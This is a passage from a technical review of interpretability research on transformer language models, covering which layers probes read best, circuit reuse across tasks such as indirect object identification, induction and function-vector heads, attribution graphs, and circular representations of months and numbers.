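| **By task** | | | | |
| Classification | 287 | 42.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% |
| Classifying sentence pairs | 158 | 13.3% | 30.4% | 56.3% |
| Sentence similarity | 82 | 13.4% | 40.2% | 46.3% |
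| Multiple-choice questions | 90 | 33.3% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| **By readout** | | | | |
| Mean pooling | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Last token | 150 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| CLS token | 244 | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Sentence pair | 79 | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

Across all tasks, only 140 of the 617 runs (23%) peaked in the middle third. The middle layers are loosely defined here as extending to about 80% depth, so some runs in the last column would also count as middle. Even so, classification has hardly any peaks in the middle third and many on either side.

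The readout seems to explain much of this. Batra and colleagues used mean pooling only for classification, but the task alone doesn't seem to account for its 61.1%, since only 33 of the 143 classification runs with other readouts (23%) peaked in the first third. The difference makes sense because averaging gives the probe direct access to every word, and a review containing "dreadful" and "boring" is easy to classify at the first few layers. A CLS vector starts out the same for every text, and attention has to bring information into it layer by layer.

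Mean pooling also outperformed the CLS readout in 96% of matched classification comparisons, by 8.3 points on average. An early peak can be the best result available for a task, but it is weak evidence of abstraction because the task may only require recognising words.

The training objective also affects which layers do best. T5-type models, which learn to restore missing stretches of text, always scored highest on classification in the first third of their layers with the mean and last-token readouts. Among models trained to fill in masked words, a layer in the first third came within one point of the best layer's score in 60.4% of classification runs but only 3.1% of sentence-similarity runs.

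The results for decoder-only models, the family that includes current chatbots, look closer to the usual claim. Their median best depth was 54%, and half of the runs peaked between 33% and 69%. But this is the weakest part of the study, because it covers only four small decoders (GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B) and tests them only on multiple-choice questions. The best layer beat the last layer by just 1.6 points on average.

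Half of the decoder runs also use a readout labelled CLS, although GPT-style models have no CLS token. The label probably refers to the first position. If so, the vector there cannot contain anything about the rest of the question, because a decoder processes text only from left to right. Which layer scores best in those runs would then depend mostly on noise.

### Choosing a layer without labels

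Since the best layer moves around, Batra and colleagues looked for a way to choose it from the geometry of the representations alone. Their Stable Geometry Index (SGI) gives each layer $\ell$ a score,

$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell,$$

and selects the layer with the highest one. The ingredients come from the layer's matrix of representations, and the method rescales each of them across the layers of one model so that they are comparable.

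- $R_\ell$ rewards irregular spectra. If the singular values follow a power law, they lie on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes. With $\tilde{x}_\ell$ as the rescaled quality of that fit, $R_\ell = (1-\tilde{x}_\ell)^2$, so a *worse* fit scores higher.
- $C_\ell$ rewards a high effective rank. If $Z_\ell$ is the rescaled logarithmic value, $C_\ell = Z_\ell(1+Z_\ell)$.
- $S_\ell$ rewards a high intrinsic dimension and a small ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. A large ratio means that some directions are so weak that a probe would have to amplify them, along with any noise.
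- $P_\ell$ is a preference for a certain depth. It rescales $d^4(1-d)$, where $d$ is relative depth, and this expression is largest at $d = 0.8$.

Batra and colleagues tested the index, SGI, on 383 combinations of model, dataset, readout and probe, all with BERT-style encoders. The layers it chose beat the last layer by 1.20 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54). Always choosing the best layer would have gained 3.00 points, so SGI achieved 40% of the possible gain. It chose one of the three best layers 52% of the time, while the last layer was among the three best 39% of the time.

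Single geometric measures did worse. Choosing a layer by effective rank alone gained 0.45 points, while choosing by participation ratio or intrinsic dimension gave scores 0.71 and 0.90 points below the last layer, respectively. The mid-depth peak in intrinsic dimension is therefore a poor guide to the best layer, at least in encoders of this kind.

The depth preference contributes a good deal, since the gain falls to 0.73 points without it. SGI has no fitted coefficients, but Batra and colleagues compared alternative formulas on the same 383 combinations and the full version outperformed them all, so some of its advantage may not carry over to new data.

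For decoders, SGI gained only 0.11 of the 1.6 available points. The main models range from 66 million to 581 million parameters, which is small by current standards. In a small additional test on larger models, SGI gained 0.89 points over the last layer in Qwen3.5-4B, but the best layer was still 2.90 points better. This result comes from only six comparisons. A researcher with a large decoder would do better to test a range of layers on a few labelled examples than to rely on SGI.

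### Separating meaning from wording

Task scores don't show why a layer does well. To find out whether a layer represents meaning, a researcher has to vary meaning and wording separately.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* uses sets of three texts. The original might be "The dog chased the cat", the paraphrase "A hound ran after a kitten", and the distractor "The cat chased the dog", which has the same words as the original but a different meaning. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Errors became less common in the later layers but persisted at every depth. Models trained to judge similarity were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but even they struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation.

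The same study trained linear probes to identify the token at each position. The probes were accurate in the first layers and least accurate around mid-depth. Accuracy rose somewhat in later layers and was low again at the end. So the middle layers in these models make the exact words harder to identify before they arrange texts reliably by meaning.

Translation is a stronger test because a sentence and its translation may share no words. Much of this work uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector to see which words the model would predict at that point. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) raised the question of whether multilingual models use a "latent" language internally, whatever the language of the text.

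*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes more broadly that a model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in a shared space, whatever their language or format. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain combines information from regions specialised for particular senses. In the study, sentences with the same meaning in different languages had similar representations in the intermediate layers. Researchers could use the logit lens to interpret this space through the model's dominant training language, usually English. A vision-language model showed a similar pattern with images, as did an audio-language model with sound.

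The logit lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, and if most of the training text was English, the nearest token to a language-neutral concept may well be an English word. An English readout therefore doesn't mean that the model translates everything into English. Similarity across languages could also come from names, numbers or topics that stay the same in translation. The interventions are better evidence of a shared representation. When the researchers changed activations using English while the model was processing another language, the output moved in the intended direction, so the later layers must be able to use at least some of the shared representation whatever the input language.

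Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, controlled for topic and vocabulary by writing sequences that follow abstract patterns, using two sets of words that don't overlap. For example, the pattern ABBA becomes "cat dog dog cat" with one set and "oil pig pig oil" with the other. Each prompt had two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third.

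Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to identify the pattern from prompts in one vocabulary and tested it on prompts in the other. The probe read only what each layer added to the residual stream, so it couldn't rely on information from earlier layers. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. A second probe, trained to identify the last visible word, did worse over the same range. They conclude that the middle layers turn information about particular words into information about rules, and report the same qualitative pattern in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families.

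The transfer between vocabularies is the strongest part of this evidence, because recognising words cannot produce it. Chance is too low a baseline, though, because a probe could score about 50% by detecting only which of the last three words matched. Each of the three possible openings, AAB, ABA and ABB, belonged to two of the six patterns, so the match would narrow the answer to two. A higher score requires information from the earlier examples.

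The loss of word identity is less certain, because a layer may leave a word alone without removing it from the stream. But the lexicality study's token probes did read the full stream, and their performance dipped at mid-depth, which makes Zhang and colleagues' interpretation more plausible.

Two of Zhang and colleagues' supporting measurements are weaker evidence. In one, the overall arrangement of representations in the two vocabularies agreed best in the middle layers, but the sequences included patterns of three and four words, so length could account for part of the agreement. In the other, intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers, which seems to contradict the mid-depth peak that Cheng and colleagues and others measured. But Zhang and colleagues used successive tokens from the answers to 50 maths questions, not single tokens from unrelated texts.

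Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on these layers. They recorded how strongly each attention head acted at each step as the model answered maths questions. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the next step was available only from the two together, and how much either head provided alone. Heads with more of this joint information, which they call composition-oriented, were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy on the GSM8K maths benchmark fell the most when they removed heads starting with the most composition-oriented. Removing heads at random did less damage, and starting with the least composition-oriented did the least.

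This shows that the ranking finds heads that matter for arithmetic. It doesn't connect those heads to the ABBA representations, which came from a different task. The ranking scores also came from only ten questions. The composition-oriented heads are mostly in the middle layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they matter because of how they combine information or because of where they are. Removing random heads from the same layers would help separate these two explanations.

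### Deleting and swapping layers

Deleting a middle layer usually does little damage, although we would expect serious damage if the middle layers did the most important work. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely increased the prediction error. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust.

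This is possible because the residual stream is a sum, so deleting a layer directly removes only one term. Suppose 32 layers each add a vector of the same length, all at right angles. Without one of them, the sum still has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{31/32} \approx 0.98$ with the original. In a real model, deleting a layer would also change the outputs of later layers, but the example shows how small one layer's contribution to the total can be.

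Lad and colleagues used these experiments, among others, to propose that models work in four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** The first layers combine neighbouring tokens, so that the pieces of a word or name form one unit in context.
2. **Feature engineering.** The model gradually builds up features specific to the task and to the things the text mentions.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, representations align more closely with the vocabulary as specialised components begin to favour particular next tokens.
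4. **Residual sharpening.** The last layer removes features that the prediction no longer needs.

The last stage fits Skean and colleagues' explanation of why final-layer embeddings do worse, since a classifier may need features that are useless for choosing the next word. If representations align with the vocabulary only from the halfway point on, a lack of readable words in earlier layers under the logit lens is weak evidence that the meaning isn't there yet. The stages remain a hypothesis, which Lad and colleagues based on eight models.

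Another possible explanation for the robustness is that each layer does very little. Zhang and colleagues cite *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) for the conclusion that adding layers or parameters does not necessarily make a model better at combining features or reasoning in several steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) looked for conditions under which models use more of their layers, comparing base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions of Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One measure compared the direction of each layer's addition with that of the existing residual stream, and another used the logit lens to follow the prediction as it formed. The models underused their depth at every size, after every kind of training and on tasks of different difficulty. The exact amount of unused depth is uncertain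 because, according to the study, measures of effective depth need better validation.

This explanation is compatible with the one that puts abstraction in the middle layers. Ten layers could build a representation of a rule together, with each making a small change and several able to compensate for a missing one. Deleting any one of them would then have little effect, even though the group is essential. Backup heads show that a deletion can also have a small effect because of duplicated work. Deleting a single layer can't distinguish a layer that does almost nothing from one whose work another layer can replace.

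The choice of test also affects the result. Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict, so average accuracy can stay high while a harder ability disappears. Suppose that deleting a layer changed the top prediction at only 5% of positions. A worked maths answer of 100 tokens would contain about five changes, and one wrong digit is enough to make the answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that benchmarks such as GSM8K are more sensitive to layer interventions than many other tasks.

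One of their own experiments prevents other layers from compensating. They subtracted an earlier layer's contribution from the input to a later layer and recomputed only that later layer. Later layers changed most when the missing contribution came from the middle of the model, which counts against the idea that the middle layers are idle. However, the measure doesn't adjust for the size of the contribution removed, and subtracting a larger vector will usually cause a larger change whatever it represents. A fairer comparison would also subtract a random vector of the same length.

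If neighbouring layers each make small changes, they should hold much the same information, and the exact position of the best layer should matter less than studies of best layers imply. Batra and colleagues' results for decoders fit this, since the best layer was only slightly better than the last layer. A researcher choosing where to read a concept would then do better to look for a range of layers that work about equally well than to trust a single peak, which could move with a different readout or text sample.

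## Which circuit parts are reused across tasks and models?

Circuit studies try to identify which components within layers produce a behavior, because deleting or swapping whole layers can't reveal these components. One of the smallest circuits found needs only two attention heads.

### Induction heads

A previous-token head leaves a trace of each token at the next position, and an induction head uses these traces to continue repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada", the model can predict "Lovelace" even if it never saw the name in training. An attention head computes a *query* vector at the current position and a *key* vector at each earlier one, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches the key at any position with a trace of "Ada", so the head attends to the first "Lovelace"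 and copies it.

The same two attention heads complete a sequence of the form A B ... A with B, whatever the tokens are. They have to be in different layers because the second head uses the first one's output.

Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in 2021 in a two-layer model without MLP layers, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in both small and large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Larger models are much harder to analyse from their weights, so the paper defined induction heads by their copying behaviour. A head in a large model that meets this definition may therefore not work by exactly the steps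 above.

The usual test gives the model a random sequence of tokens twice and measures how much each token in the second copy attends to the token that followed it in the first. Because the tokens are random, the model can't just be completing a familiar phrase.

### Function-vector heads

A prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" requires more than copying, because the answer, "small", doesn't appear in it. Function-vector (FV) heads are a second proposed mechanism for in-context learning. Their outputs encode the task, in this case "give the opposite". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

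To score a head $a$ on a task $t$, they took prompts $\tilde{p}$ with the example answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with $\bar{a}^t$, its average over intact prompts, and measured the gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

Summing the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a single vector for the task. In most of the models, inserting this vector a third of the way through the network restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

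Induction heads and FV heads are mostly different heads. Seven of the models had no head in the top 2% on both scores, and the others had an overlap of 5–15%. Two random sets of 20 heads from a model with 1,024 would share only 0.4 heads on average, so finding no overlap is not very surprising. The two scores are related, since a typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

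This correlation affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on in-context tasks fell more than when they removed random heads. When they spared the induction heads that were also in the top 2% for FV, accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell about as much as with random heads. Removing FV heads that weren't top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two ablations widened with model size. They chose the FV heads using one set of tasks and tested on others, so the result doesn't come from choosing heads to suit the test tasks.

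Earlier researchers credited induction heads partly because they used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads affected that measure more than FV heads did. Both results can be right, because predicting the next word of a long document and inferring a task from ten examples are different abilities.

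Many FV heads started out as induction heads, with high induction scores early in training that later declined. In seven Pythia models, induction appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV behaviour at around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction, and suggest that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex FV mechanism. But the one-way pattern is less surprising given the timing, because FV behaviour appears so late that hardly any head could start as an FV head. Removing induction heads early in training would test their suggestion better.

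### The circuit for names, and a second task that uses it

In the names task that Merullo and colleagues studied, the model has to choose the name that appears only once. This task is called indirect object identification, and Wang and colleagues first described its circuit in 2022.

In the first of the circuit's three steps, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name. In the second, inhibition heads change the queries of the mover heads so that the mover heads attend less to that name. In the third, the mover heads copy whatever they attend to. The circuit recurs in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, but one part has opposite effects in the two models. GPT-2 Medium has a negative mover head that attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit, while the corresponding heads in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the correct name.

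In the colours task, the prompt contains one worked example, then a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This circuit relies on "content gatherer" heads instead of inhibition heads. They carry the name of the requested object to the last position. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

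The inhibition heads were still active in the colours task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. To make these heads behave as they do in the names task, Merullo and colleagues forced all three of them, along with the negative mover head, to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours on each prompt. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model still got right every prompt it had got right before. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and adjusting only the negative mover gave 78.1%.

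The intervention requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can test the circuit but can't be used to improve the model. The negative mover's result was close to guaranteed, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads' result is more informative because they work mainly through other heads. After the adjustment, the mover heads gave 8.7 percentage points less attention to the wrong colours on average and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer, as expected from the names circuit. So the link between inhibition heads and mover heads still works in a task where the model doesn't normally make good use of it.

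Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model can't do this on its own because the information arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may have to act before the name of the requested object is fully available.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

The 78% overlap between the two circuits means that 25 heads belong to both, four belong only to the names circuit and three only to the colours circuit. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads. Random sets of 29 and 28 heads would have on average

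$$\frac{29 \times 28}{384} \approx 2.1$$

heads in common, or about 4% of their union.

This baseline makes reuse look stronger than it is, because many heads do little on any prompt. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that 43–78% of the heads in models of about 1 billion parameters mainly attend to the first token. But even if three quarters of GPT-2 Medium's heads could not be in any circuit, we would expect only about 8.5 shared heads by chance.

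Unrelated tasks make a better baseline. Merullo and colleagues traced a circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Of its 18 components, three were also in the names circuit and four in the colours circuit. For "The capital of France is", four of the circuit's 16 components were in both the names and colours circuits, and all four were mover heads. The architecture allows attention to move either the country or its capital to the last position. In this circuit, early MLP layers build up the representation at "France", and mover heads then attend from "is" to "France" and directly promote "Paris". This suggests that the model has largely looked up the capital before attention moves information to the last position.

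These comparisons suggest that 78% is higher than the typical overlap. Merullo and colleagues chose the colours task because it seemed to need the same strategy as the names task. The overlap also shrank in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in GPT-2 Large, and none in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, at least four of the ten heads from the names task still behaved as mover heads in the colours task, but were no longer among the most important. A larger model may have enough heads of each kind to use different ones for different tasks.

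### Does the algorithm outlast the heads?

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used the names task, the later-year task, and two tasks about grammar and pronouns. At each checkpoint, they used a fast approximation of patching to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

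Individual heads changed roles even after performance had levelled off. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which turned "Thursday" into "Friday" or "11" into "12", lost this ability near the end of training, just as a head six layers deeper gained it.

To find out whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues split the names circuit into its three steps. For each step, they measured the combined effect of all the heads that could contribute, and what share of it ran through the heads expected to contribute. These shares stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits differed in some ways between sizes. For example, Pythia-160M's circuit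 had no duplicate-token heads.

This is good evidence that a known algorithm persists, but with a share of 50%, other mechanisms may operate alongside it. Tigges and colleagues reconstructed the algorithm for only one of the four tasks, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions. All the models also come from one family and learned from the same dataset. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compared the names task across different architectures and found that both the particular heads and the type of attention pattern that carried the signal differed between models. The stability that Tigges and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on how similar the Pythia models are.

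Successor heads seem to recur more consistently across models, since researchers have found them in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and several others. One such head can handle numbers, days and other ordered lists, so it may also be reused across tasks.

### Combining circuits

If circuits are reusable parts, combining two of them might produce a new ability. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tried this in *Circuit Compositions*, using a 58-million-parameter model they trained to edit strings. The model learned ten operations, including copying, reversing and repeating a string, and "echo", which copies a string and adds its last symbol once more. For each operation, they trained a mask that kept as few individual activations as possible while preserving the model's output. The resulting circuits contained between 13% and 39% of the activations.

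Two circuits can overlap heavily without either one reliably performing the other's task. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols each contained about 16% of the activations. They had 42% of their union in common, compared with about 9% expected for random circuits of that size. But the reversing circuit swapped correctly only 1% of the time, and the swapping circuit reversed correctly 27% of the time.

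Reuse sometimes worked in only one direction. The repeating circuit could copy with 90% accuracy, but the copying circuit could not repeat at all, even though repeating a string is just copying it twice. The copying circuit may lack whatever makes the model start again instead of stopping.

Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that was in either one:

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
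|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both merged | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The merged circuit gained the ability to echo, which neither of its component circuits could do well, but almost lost the ability to reverse. Merging another pair, the swap and reverse circuits, raised accuracy on moving the first symbol to the end from at most 7% to 33%.

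The 78% makes these results look like stronger evidence of composition than they are. Reversing a string and then repeating it doesn't give an echo, so the model isn't running the two operations in sequence. Any merged circuit is also larger than its parts, and therefore closer to the full model, which can echo almost perfectly. Adding the same number of random activations to the repeating circuit would show how much of the gain comes from size alone. The model is a small encoder-decoder, in which one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output, so the results may not apply to chatbots.

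### Shared parts in newer models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for circuits in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, all with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, logic, the names task and science questions. When the units were whole heads and MLP blocks, the circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of the units in their union. Two random circuits, each containing a tenth of the model, would share about 5%.

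This is weaker support for reuse than it seems, because most of the shared components are MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with a tenth of the components contains about 23. If all 23 were MLP blocks, any two such circuits would have to share at least 20 of them. The Gemma circuits come close to this, with MLP blocks making up over 93% of their components under one of the two search methods.

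An ablation test supports this less exciting interpretation. Under the same method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Under the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. When Li and Subramani used individual neurons as the units instead, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same MLP block while using different neurons inside it. The few attention heads that all the tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B had general-purpose roles. The choice of method also matters a great deal, since the two methods' circuits for the *same* task overlapped by only 23%.

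Studies of particular kinds of head find more selective sharing. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared the heads that represent which task a prompt calls for across two styles of prompt for the same task. On average, 73% of a task's heads were common to both styles, and these shared heads produced the same outputs in both. Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of fact, also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

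*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to favour words merely because they occur in the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads. But the sets repeatedly contained a common component, and intervening on it also worked for other relations, which suggests that different sets of heads can share a mechanism.

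A head shared across tasks does not always do the same thing in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three facts about a small network, stating whether there were links from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One instruction asked whether a path ran from A through B to C, and another asked only about the direct link from A to C. Because the facts stayed the same, any change inside the model had to come from the instruction.

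They then nudged chosen heads and measured the effect on later heads. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the instruction more than doubled one head's influence on a later head, from 0.011 to 0.024 in standardised units. The first head's influence on another head went from clearly negative to almost zero. The pattern of influence changed with the task in all five models, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

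In a second experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett kept the prompt the same and added a vector to an early activation in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, which switched the model from reading one fact to reading another. The same later heads then responded to the other fact. Knowing whether the vector had been added also helped predict how one head would affect another. Compared with averaging over both conditions, it cut the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. If a researcher edits a shared head, testing the edit on one task may therefore not predict its effect on another.

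### Attribution graphs and feedforward loops

A circuit made of whole attention heads can't show which concepts pass between them. Attribution graphs are designed to show these concepts using the features of transcoders, which approximate what each MLP layer computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used these graphs to study how a model answers several kinds of prompt.

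For one prompt, the method replaces each MLP layer with its transcoder and records the active features. It then holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their original values. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another can be computed exactly and becomes the weight of the edge between them. The researcher removes features with little influence on the output and groups similar ones by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that this grouping can take one to two hours per graph. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why an induction head, for example, attended where it did.

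The best-known example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help promote "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the model has to supply it as an intermediate step.

Patel and colleagues checked how regularly this pattern occurs in Gemma-2-2B, using a language model to group the features automatically. They wrote 100 prompts of this kind, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method found a group of features for the right state or country in 97 of the prompts. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activation made it more likely. The intermediate step is therefore common and affects the answer, at least in this small model and for this simple type of question.

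If the Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, the three form a feedforward loop. In such a loop, A affects C both directly and through B. When the effects are linear, the total is

$$w_{AC} + w_{AB}\,w_{BC}.$$

The two routes reinforce each other if both terms have the same sign, and partly cancel if they don't.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found what amounts to a feedforward loop in Qwen3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". Features for "accountant" are already active at that point. They promote "an" both directly and by activating features for saying "a" or "an". When Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features while holding all other features fixed, which blocks the indirect route, the effect on the article was much weaker than when both routes were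 open.

The existence of such loops doesn't show that they are unusually common. Biologists define a network motif as a small pattern that occurs far more often in a network than in randomised versions of it. *Topological Generalizations of network motifs* gives the example of the feedforward loop in the gene regulation of the bacterium *E. coli*, where it can filter out brief signals. This filtering depends on timing, so it doesn't explain why a transformer would need the loop while computing a single token.

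*Edge usage, motifs and regulatory logic for cell cycling genetic networks* (2013) describes the standard randomised network, which keeps the number of incoming and outgoing connections at every node. This isn't enough for an attribution graph, where influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. The graph can't contain cycles, so every triangle in it is a feedforward loop.

Suppose a graph has 40 features, and each earlier feature has a 20% chance of affecting each later one. There are 9,880 ways to choose three features, and all three connections are present with probability $0.2^3$, so about 79 feedforward loops appear by chance. If a researcher compared this graph with random networks that had the same number of connections but let them point in either direction, about a quarter of the triangles in those networks would be cycles, leaving about 59 feedforward loops. The original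 graph would seem to have a third more feedforward loops than expected, even though its connections were chosen at random.

A fair null model would have to preserve the order of the layers, each feature's number of connections, and the constraint that information can't flow to earlier tokens. It should also go through the same pruning and grouping, since merging 40 features into seven groups changes the number of triangles. *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* (2020) describes a more flexible alternative, a statistical model that can reproduce several properties of a network at once. Its version for gene networks already includes a term for triangles of this kind, so a researcher would have to leave that term out to test for an excess of them.

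No peer-reviewed study seems to have compared the number of feedforward loops in language models with a null model of this sort. For now, the loop is a useful description of particular circuits, but there is no good evidence that it is more common in these models than chance would predict.

### Are the reused parts in the middle?

The table gives depths for the parts that researchers have located most precisely. Layers count from zero.

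| Part | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duplicate-token and induction heads for names and colours | GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | 6–9 | 25–38% |
| Inhibition heads adjusted in the repair | GPT-2 Medium | 12–13 | 50–54% |
| Negative mover adjusted in the repair | GPT-2 Medium | 19 | 79% |
| Main mover heads for names and colours | GPT-2 Medium | 15–19 | 63–79% |
| Mover heads that also serve capitals | GPT-2 Medium | 16–20 | 67–83% |
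| Five heads common to names and colours | GPT-2 Large (36 layers) | 21–27 | 58–75% |
| Main successor head, before and after it changed | Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 5, then 11 | 42%, then 92% |

Most of these fall between 30% and 80% depth, but so would half of a random selection of heads, because that range covers half of the model. Merullo and colleagues describe all four heads in their repair as middle-layer heads, although one is near the upper edge of the range.

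The other results give less precise locations. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads mostly in early-middle layers and FV heads slightly deeper. Li and Subramani's circuits were mostly in the later layers. Mondorf and colleagues' copying circuit used every layer of the decoder. In the Dallas example, "Texas" must come after "Dallas" and before "Austin", which leaves a wide range of possible layers.

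A head's depth seems to depend mainly on when its step has to happen. Heads that detect a repeated word come early because later heads use their signal, and mover heads come late because they write the answer. Even this constraint can be loose, since the successor head's function in Pythia-160M moved from the middle of the model to its last layer during training. A researcher looking for a reusable head would therefore do better to test heads at every depth for the step it performs than to search only the middle layers.

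## How does a shared mechanism compute with a geometric representation?

Engels and colleagues found that several models arrange the months in a circle. Llama-3.1-8B seems to work out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving halfway around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the addition to a small group of neurons that the model also uses for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

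### Why the circle looked like the answer

Twelve months spaced evenly around a circle are 30 degrees apart. If January is at 30 degrees, August is at 240. Adding six months is a half-turn, which takes August to 420 degrees. That is the same position as 60 degrees, which is February, so the calculation needs no separate step for passing the end of the year. According to Engels and colleagues, small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after a fixed value, compute with circles.

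Engels and colleagues also found causal evidence in larger models. They used a probe to find the circle at the token for the month or day, moved the activation to the position of a different month or day on that circle, and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

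The experiment shows that the model can read the month from the circle, but not how the model adds. Any method of adding must first identify the month in the question, so a model that read "August" from the circle and converted it to 8 would respond to the intervention in the same way.

Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes also count against rotation. On a circle, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". Feucht and colleagues asked the model for the month that comes 1 to 24 months after each month of the year. It was always right when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when they added up to more. Longer offsets explain only part of this gap. For offsets of up to 12, the reported totals imply that the model was right about two-thirds of the time when the answer fell in the following year.

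This is only a hint, though. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 such questions correctly when Engels and colleagues worded the prompt differently and counted only month names as possible answers.

### Numbers on several circles

Earlier researchers had found that language models represent a number as a set of positions on circles with different periods. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ has the coordinates

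$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

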